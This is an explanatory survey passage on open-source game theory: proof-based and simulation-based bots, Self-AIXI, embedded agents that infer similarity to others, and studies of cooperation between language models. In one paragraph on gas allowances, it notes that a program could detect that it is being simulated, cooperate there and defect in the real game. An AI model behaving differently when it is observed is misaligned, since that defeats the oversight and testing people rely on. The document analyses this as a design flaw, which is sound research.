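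With the shared list, a full folk theorem holds, apart from borderline cases. Simulation can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, if ε is small enough. The shared numbers also let the players choose an outcome by lottery, for example to decide who exploits whom.

Filan objected that the world has many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them, so the players still have to coordinate. Oesterheld agreed that this was a drawback that the original program didn't have. The programs still halt if the players choose different values of ε, but the folk theorem assumes that they use the same ε and the same list. This assumption is weaker than assuming a shared reflective oracle, because a list of random numbers contains no predictions about anyone.

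### What simulation can't sustain without the list

Without a shared list, each program can use its own random numbers for its simulations. Both programs still halt, but Ann's simulated rounds may be quite different from Bob's.

This does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. Cooper and colleagues prove the same folk theorem for these games, except that it doesn't cover lotteries. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, since Ann's payoff is 3q − p. The game with Ann, Bob and Carol is another. If Bob defects with probability q, he gains 5q. Ann and Carol each notice with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each can then reduce his payoff by 3. He loses at least 6q(1 − ε) in total, whether or not they notice on the same occasions, so defecting leaves him worse off if ε is below ⅙.

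In other games it does matter. Three pirates share 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves any cooperators with nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get any gold. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

With a shared list, the other two pirates see the same simulated defection and both hire lawyers. Without a shared list, the first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability ¾ and uses a single random number to decide for all the simulated rounds. Each of the others then independently sees the first pirate defect in every simulated round or in none. Both hire lawyers with probability ¾ · ¾ = 9/16, and the first pirate then averages 9. Otherwise, the first pirate gets 14 or 10, which averages 13. The overall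 average is 9/16 · 9 + 7/16 · 13 = 10.75, which is better than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

Simulating an opponent more than once sometimes encourages more cooperation. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can either keep it all or return $4. Ann runs Bob's program once and sends the money if it returns $4. If Bob returns $4 with probability f, he expects f(6 − 4f), which is highest at f = ¾, where he gets $2.25. If Ann instead runs his program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times, he expects f²(6 − 4f). This is highest at f = 1, so he does best by returning $4 every time. Ann can simulate Bob's program twice because it doesn't need to simulate hers.

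But without shared random numbers, no program that only simulates can make the pirates cooperate. Cooper and colleagues look at each program's simulation depth, which varies randomly between runs. A pirate can submit a program that defects only when its depth reaches some number t, and another program detects this only if it simulates at least one level deeper.

1. Suppose the first pirate's program reaches depth t with probability at least ¾.
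2. To deter it from defecting at that depth, the second pirate's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least ¾.
3. By the same reasoning, the first pirate's program must then reach depth t + 2 with probability at least ¾, and so on without end.

A program that always halts can't meet this demand for every depth. Simulation alone therefore sustains fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and nobody has yet determined exactly which outcomes it can sustain.

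### Cooperation between different kinds of program

If Ann and Bob design their programs separately, one program may rely on proof and the other on simulation. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that such programs usually cooperate with each other. The note ignores limits on proof length.

Suppose Ann submits DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, and Bob submits the grounded FairBot. Let A be the sentence "Ann's program cooperates" and B the sentence "Bob's program cooperates".

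1. PA ⊢ A → B, because Bob's program either cooperates outright or copies Ann's.
2. PA ⊢ □B → A, by the definition of DupocBot.
3. PA ⊢ □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem.

Ann's program finds the proof and cooperates, so Bob's does too. CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, needs only line 1.

PrudentBot is more difficult because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test so that PrudentBot accepts an opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot cooperates with grounded FairBots whose ε is at most 0.05. If ε is larger, PrudentBot defects and gets 3ε.

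With θ at most 1 − ε and ε at most ⅔, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. For designers who never meet, this is much more robust than tolerating an extra space, because Ann doesn't need to know which method Bob chose. She still needs to know that he wants a program that rewards cooperation, and if he uses PrudentBot, they need compatible values of ε and θ.

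### Simulation compared with proof

Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof and "less mind-bending". It is also easier to program. Whether it is faster depends on the opponent. Filan found it wasteful that two grounded FairBots simulate each other about 1/ε times, when the length of a Löbian proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the situation and work out the result without running the simulations. The compiler would then be proving something, but only in an easy special case. Searching through every possible proof, though, is usually far slower than running a hundred simulations.

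Simulation depends less than proof on how the opponent's program is written. DupocBot defects against a cooperative program if the program's code is too tangled for it to prove cooperation, while the grounded FairBot runs the program and cooperates. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about large neural networks, which anyone can run even though it may be impossible to prove anything about their behaviour. However, simulation requires the opponent's program to finish.

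Proof is better at preventing exploitation, since FairBot and DupocBot lose nothing to a defector and the grounded FairBot loses ε. All three cooperate with CooperateBot, although they could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a fault if someone intelligent submitted the CooperateBot. Suppose Bob tosses a coin and submits either CooperateBot or the program that Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot. If Ann's program defects against CooperateBot, she gets 3 half the time and at most 0 the other half, so she averages at most 1.5, compared with 2 if she cooperates with both. She could get 2.5 by defecting only against TitForTatBot. To prevent that, Bob would have to add a program that checks for it, then another that checks for the next trick, and so on.

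Ann wants to know whether Bob's program would still cooperate if hers defected. She can't find out by running his program on her code, because his program responds to the code she actually submitted. Filan suggested finding where Bob's program stores its prediction of her move and changing it, but thought this was "very hacky".

### An attempt to replace nested simulation

A 2026 forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, tried something similar in order to avoid long chains of simulation. The goal was a program that cooperates with any "nice" opponent, meaning one that cooperates with programs it believes will cooperate with it.

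The first version ran the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. An opponent can easily cheat this test by cooperating with programs that ignore their opponents and defecting against all others.

The second version edited the opponent's code so that any simulation of this program would return "cooperate". The program then checked whether the edited opponent could still defect, and cooperated if it couldn't. The grounded FairBot passes, because after the edit both of its instructions lead to cooperation. The edit must leave other simulations alone. Otherwise, a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with DefectBot would pass too, because the edit would replace the result of its test with "cooperate".

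This version fails against its own copy. The copy never simulates its opponent, so the edit changes nothing, the check can't reach a conclusion, and both programs defect. Extending the edit to programs that inspect their opponents instead of running them would not be enough, because the copy inspects an edited version of its opponent. The edit would also have to cover inspections of altered code. A hostile program could then rewrite its opponent's code to output "defect", inspect that code, and have the result replaced with "cooperate".

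It also fails against BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. The edit removes the slow simulation, so BudgetBot correctly counts as nice. But in the real game, BudgetBot may run out of time and defect against a program that has already decided to cooperate. The grounded FairBot can also make BudgetBot run out of time, but FairBot's own simulation would normally show the defection, and FairBot would copy it.

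A commenter proposed giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, called gas, and letting it pass part of this to the programs it simulates. Every chain of simulations would then end without a random stop. But a program that had access to the size of the full allowance could detect that it was being simulated because its own allowance was smaller. It could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

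## Agents that predict themselves along with others, 2023 to 2026

A program that simulates its opponent needs the opponent's code. If Ann doesn't have Bob's code but knows that he resembles her, she can still use her own behaviour as evidence of what he will do. Superrational players reason this way, but they assume the resemblance. An agent could infer the resemblance if it had beliefs about its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but it has no beliefs about which action it will take.

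### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that does predict its own actions. AIXI chooses by working through every possible future, assuming that it will take the best action at each later step. Self-AIXI relies on a prediction of what it will actually do:

1. It has beliefs about its environment, which it updates on its observations.
2. It has separate beliefs about its own policy, the rule that turns its past into its next action. It updates these on its own actions.
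3. For each available action, it estimates its total reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by only one step. But once the agent has seen itself make such improvements, it predicts that it will keep making them. If it plans one step ahead and expects its future self to do the same, it is in effect planning two steps ahead, and so on. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI.

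Those assumptions rule out cases where an agent avoids a situation because it underestimates how well it would act there. Suppose the agent can take $6 now, or turn it down for a second choice that pays $10 if it chooses correctly. If it predicts that it would choose correctly half the time, it values the second choice at $5 and takes the $6. Even if it would have chosen correctly every time, it never finds out. Catt and colleagues assumed, roughly, that the agent doesn't underestimate its future self much more after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this assumption fails for the kind of priors AIXI uses. To fix this, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes having the agent occasionally act at random, so that it discovers what it would do in situations it normally avoids.

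Self-AIXI also needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its real policy must be among those it considers. Catt and colleagues did not prove that this is possible. Wyeth and colleagues later showed that it is possible with a reflective oracle, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently showed the same.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else. So if it discovers that it tends to cooperate, it learns nothing about Bob, even if Bob runs the same program.

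### One set of beliefs about the agent and its world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, combines the two sets of beliefs. Its agents consider possible universes, each of which is a program λ that generates the agent's whole history, including the agent's own actions. After a history h, λ gives the probability λ(a | h) that the agent takes action a and the probability λ(e | h, a) that it then observes e.

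The agent's overall prediction, ρ, is the average of these universes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. It updates the weights twice in each round, first on its action and then on what it observes. The first update lets Ann learn about Bob from her own action. When she considers cooperating, she gives more weight to universes in which she cooperates. If Bob resembles her in many of those, she also expects him to cooperate.

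The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under these conditional predictions, which the paper calls an embedded best response. This is a form of evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. ρ must give every action nonzero probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. For example, an agent certain that it would defect could not work out what its cooperating would be evidence of.

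The paper also measures how closely an agent's beliefs about itself are tied to its beliefs about the world. If π is a policy, ν an environment and w the prior, the degree of functional similarity is

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies. Ann thinks Bob has the same policy as she does with probability 0.1, and that otherwise his is drawn independently from the same 1,000. Any particular pair of identical policies then has a prior probability of about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if the policies were independent. This makes S about 6.7 bits. If Ann and Bob have the same policy, the limit on her total prediction error falls by the same amount, from 19.9 bits to 13.3. If their policies differ, the limit rises by 0.15 bits. These are only upper limits, but the paper also proves that the joint beliefs never predict worse than the separate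 ones when averaged over the universes Ann considers possible.

Agents often resemble each other, since two AI systems may come from the same base model, and two designers may find the same solution to a problem. The paper adds an argument from simplicity. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing an agent and its copy takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore ties an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world. The paper proves that this happens whichever programming language defines the prior, and that S can be arbitrarily large for some pairs.

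Simplicity gives Ann a reason to take seriously the possibility that Bob is a copy, but not to assume it. Any one pair of copies gets far more weight than any one pair of unrelated agents, but there are far more unrelated pairs. The total weight on "Bob is a copy" is therefore a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and its size depends on the programming language.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with an explicit prior

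Let α be Ann's prior probability that Bob is an exact copy of her. If he isn't, she treats his policy as drawn independently from the same prior as hers. Let c be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

1. The probability that both cooperate is αc + (1 − α)c². The first term covers copies and the second covers independent players.
2. Ann's own probability of cooperating is c. Dividing by it gives the probability that Bob cooperates if she does, which is α + (1 − α)c.
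3. Similarly, the probability that Bob cooperates if she defects is (1 − α)c.
4. So her cooperation raises her estimate of his by exactly α.

She therefore cooperates if α is above ⅓, given the payoff formula 3q − p. If α is 0.4 and c is 0.5, cooperating gives her 3 · 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and defecting gives her 3 · 0.3 = 0.9. If α is 0.2 and c is still 0.5, cooperating gives her 0.8 and defecting gives her 1.2. The paper uses slightly different payoffs, for which the threshold is ½.

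Now let Ann and Bob play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Both start with α = 0.1, and they really are copies, though neither knows it. Both therefore defect at first. Each round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies, because independent players would sometimes differ. If m is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves so far, Ann's probability that Bob is a copy has become

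α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose half of all policies would have defected in the first round, 30% in the first two rounds, and 20% in the first three:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Probability that Bob is a copy** | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| **Ann's next move** | D | D | D | C |

In the fourth round both cooperate. Their moves match again, so the probability doesn't fall, and they cooperate from then on. Both agents consider the policy of defecting for three rounds and then cooperating forever, so each has a grain of truth about the other.

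Ann and Bob may also never reach this point. If half of all policies would go on defecting forever against a defector, m never falls below 0.5, and they need an α above 0.2 to begin cooperating. With α = 0.1 they defect in every round, although they are exact copies. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on how much similarity they believe in at the start, as well as on how similar they are.

### Embedded equilibria

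The paper defines new equilibrium concepts because these outcomes are not Nash equilibria of the single-round game. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens, though they can be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

Suppose Ann believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. Under this belief, she defects only when Bob does, so she expects 0 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. As ε shrinks to zero, her prediction approaches certain mutual cooperation, and if Bob reasons in the same way, both cooperate. But she could instead believe that with probability ε she defects while Bob cooperates. Her prediction would still approach mutual cooperation, but she would now expect 3 from defecting, so she would defect. Her choice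 therefore depends on what she expects Bob to do if she defects, even though she gives defecting almost no probability.

In an embedded equilibrium, the agents derive such beliefs from a shared probability distribution over the ways they might depend on one another. Kinship might determine which dependencies are possible, for example, or a designer might require all the agents to use the same policy. An agent that considers an action it never takes uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. In a correlated equilibrium, a standard concept, players follow private signals from a common device. Mutual cooperation isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who ignores such a signal doesn't expect the others to change their moves.

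In a repeated game where each agent knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves, agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also all start from the same ρ, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had shown that play in an ordinary subjective equilibrium always matches play in some Nash equilibrium. But play in some subjective embedded equilibria doesn't match play in any embedded equilibrium.

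The guarantee means much less when agents must also learn what their rewards are. The paper proves that any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. This is the problem of dogmatic priors again, and evidential reasoning could make it worse. An embedded agent may treat deviating from its policy as itself evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never deviate.

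### Making the predictions consistent

All of this requires the agent's list of universes to include the one that contains the agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter examined the common belief that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, after finding no solid proof of it. They studied joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations together and then plans as AIXI does. If joint AIXI considers only universes that ordinary programs can generate, none of them contains its own behaviour, and it fails to learn from certain sequences of actions and observations.

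A reflective oracle solves this problem, as it did for agents that predict only others. Wyeth's next post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines evidential decision theory with Solomonoff induction over programs that use such an oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces an alternative to reflective oracles called a reflective universal inductor. It answers questions only about ρ, the weighted average of all programs that use it, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about any program that uses it. Each question is whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above p after a given history. The programs in the average can use the answers, so ρ predicts agents that use ρ to predict. The paper proves that a consistent ρ exists. As with reflective oracles, an answer may be random when the probability is exactly p.

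The two devices have different drawbacks. A reflective oracle has to assign an output to programs that run forever, and it may do so arbitrarily, which distorts the average. The inductor leaves those programs out, but all the agents using it must have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future. With either device, every agent has to use the same oracle, and the paper calls the result "precomputed consistency". Kosoy's objection to shared oracles therefore applies here too.

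The paper compares ρ to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network predicts without simulating any agent, so it can't fall into an endless regress. But its predictions may be inaccurate, and they may differ from those of a network trained separately.

### Evidence and influence

A causal decision theorist would repeat the objection to superrationality, that Ann's cooperation is evidence of Bob's but doesn't influence it. The textbook example of this distinction is a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence of not having the gene, but it wouldn't change one's genes, so someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to refuse.

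One reply to that example is that the smoker already feels the taste for cigarettes, so the choice itself gives no further evidence. The same reasoning could undermine Ann's cooperation. If she can tell from her own deliberation that she is about to cooperate, her act gives her no new evidence about Bob, and she could defect at the last moment without changing her opinion of him. The embedded agents avoid this problem because they update only on their past actions and observations, not on their deliberations. It isn't clear that an agent able to inspect its own reasoning should ignore what it finds there.

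The paper's main reply is that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. Ann's deliberation happens inside the universe she is predicting, and no outside intervention replaces her move while leaving everything else unchanged. If she imagined such an intervention, she would ignore good evidence about Bob. But a causal decision theorist can predict as accurately as Ann does that copies will make the same move. The two sides disagree about whether Ann should use this prediction when she chooses.

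Functional decision theory also makes copies cooperate, but it requires a theory of logical counterfactuals that nobody has. The embedded agent needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, because it is uncertain which algorithm it is running. This is an advantage, but Ann's beliefs about what follows from an action she never takes are only as well founded as her prior.

The paper also describes an agent that cooperates because of a false belief. The agent thinks that something in its environment copies its moves, and that its own cooperation therefore causes Bob to cooperate. Nothing in its experience contradicts this belief, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it learns to cooperate much as an embedded agent does. Someone who saw only the players' moves couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

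Random exploration would reveal the difference. Suppose Ann has cooperated with her copy, Bob, for a hundred rounds and then defects because of a private coin toss. Bob tossed no such coin, so he cooperates, and she gets 3. The explicit prior above contains only deterministic policies, so a single mismatch proves to Ann that Bob is not a copy, and she defects from then on. Random exploration, the remedy for Self-AIXI's trap, would end cooperation here. The paper leaves the search for a form of exploration that suits embedded agents to future work.

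Embedded agents are not reflectively stable in general either. Unlike causal agents, they don't need to rewrite themselves when they face a copy. But they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, as causal agents do, because once the coin has landed heads, paying is evidence only that they will be $10 poorer. The paper lists safe self-modification among the problems it doesn't solve.

### Experiments with language models

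Large language models also predict their own next action the same way they predict everything else, so this theory applies naturally to them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on such models consistently converge to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas if they plan optimally. They attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent infers that its partner behaves as it does. When the agent considers cooperating, it therefore predicts that its partner will cooperate too. They propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with the embedded equilibrium when analysing such agents.

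In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. The recent models they tested consistently defected in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning before answering. The paper also cites earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less.

These results are compatible, because a model prompted for a move may not plan with its own predictions. The theory also allows for both results. In the example above, if α is below ⅓, Ann defects in a single round, even against a copy, and begins to cooperate only after several matching moves. But if similarity inference requires a special kind of planning or a long shared history, it won't help models already in use when they meet a stranger only once.

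Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, concludes that designers need to know which rules and institutions make cooperation worthwhile for such models. *CoopEval* compares several mechanisms that game theorists have proposed for this purpose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested another approach, giving models a signal of how similar they were to the other player. The models differed drastically in how they used it. Some recent models responded consistently across different games, payoffs and wordings.

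Similarity also seems to matter when nobody tells the models about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* tested 276 pairs of models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more, but produced less novel and creative work. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for differences in performance. This doesn't establish that the models noticed the similarity, because two models with similar training may have learned the same habits.

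### Imperfect, faked and assumed similarity

Inferred similarity improves on superrationality and CliqueBot because Ann treats the resemblance as a hypothesis that evidence can refute. Whether it avoids cooperation by fiat depends partly on how well it works when the resemblance is imperfect.

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will make the same move as she does with probability s, whichever move she makes. Cooperating is worth 3s − 1 to her and defecting 3(1 − s), so she cooperates if s is above ⅔. She can therefore cooperate even if she sees almost a one-in-three chance that Bob's move will differ from hers, but only if her prior includes partial resemblance. The explicit prior allows only exact copies and unrelated players, so a single different move would convince her that Bob is unrelated and she would defect, just as CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with an extra space.

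*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that cooperation can survive a noisy measure of similarity. In one example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the difference they perceive between the two thresholds is no larger than their own threshold. The perceived difference is the true one plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both submit 1, both always cooperate. If Ann lowers hers to 0.9, she cooperates with probability 0.8, but Bob also perceives a larger difference and cooperates with probability 0.9. With the payoffs used here, her expected payoff falls from 2 to 3 · 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. Neither player can gain by moving away from 1, so both submitting 1 is an equilibrium. Both submitting 0 and always defecting is also an equilibrium, so somebody still has to choose the better one.

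This works because the signal measures what determines each player's move, so Ann can't become more likely to defect without appearing less similar. Most evidence of similarity doesn't measure this directly. Bob could come from the same base model as Ann, agree with her on every test question, and differ only in following causal decision theory. Ann would then cooperate while he defected. Bob could also make himself look similar deliberately. In the repeated example, a program that matches Ann's three defections and then defects again gets 3 in the fourth round, while she gets −1. FairBot avoids this problem because it requires a proof about the opponent's actual move.

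Language models appear poorly protected against such tricks. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that changing the set of questions used to calculate the similarity signal had little or no effect on cooperation. Careful reasoning would include checking whether the similarity concerned decisions like the one the model faced. The models also systematically rated themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. If they act on that rating, they are assuming the similarity rather than inferring it.

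A safer approach is to judge the other player by its past behaviour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that cooperates with players whose behaviour suggests that they value cooperation as it does. It outcompeted earlier strategies in simulated evolution and handled games in which every interaction was different. In a one-off game, it needs to have seen how the other player treated someone else, so the approach doesn't work for two players with no record of past behaviour.

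The embedded agents therefore remove only some of the assumptions made by fiat. Nobody tells Ann that Bob is a copy of her, and she can change her mind about him. But someone still has to give her a high enough α, beliefs about what would follow from actions she never takes, and the same oracle as Bob. With the wrong prior, even two exact copies defect forever. Two FairBots don't have this problem, because they can cooperate without believing that they are alike.

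### Who does this research now

By 2026 much of the newest work came from outside MIRI. Most of the researchers who wrote the embedded-agent papers work at Google, in a team called Paradigms of Intelligence, and Hutter is at Google DeepMind. Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, advised by Hutter. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2024), Conitzer and Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a research agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with cooperation as its main aim. Conitzer also co-wrote *CoopEval*, so some researchers now study both proofs about idealised programs and the behaviour of language models.
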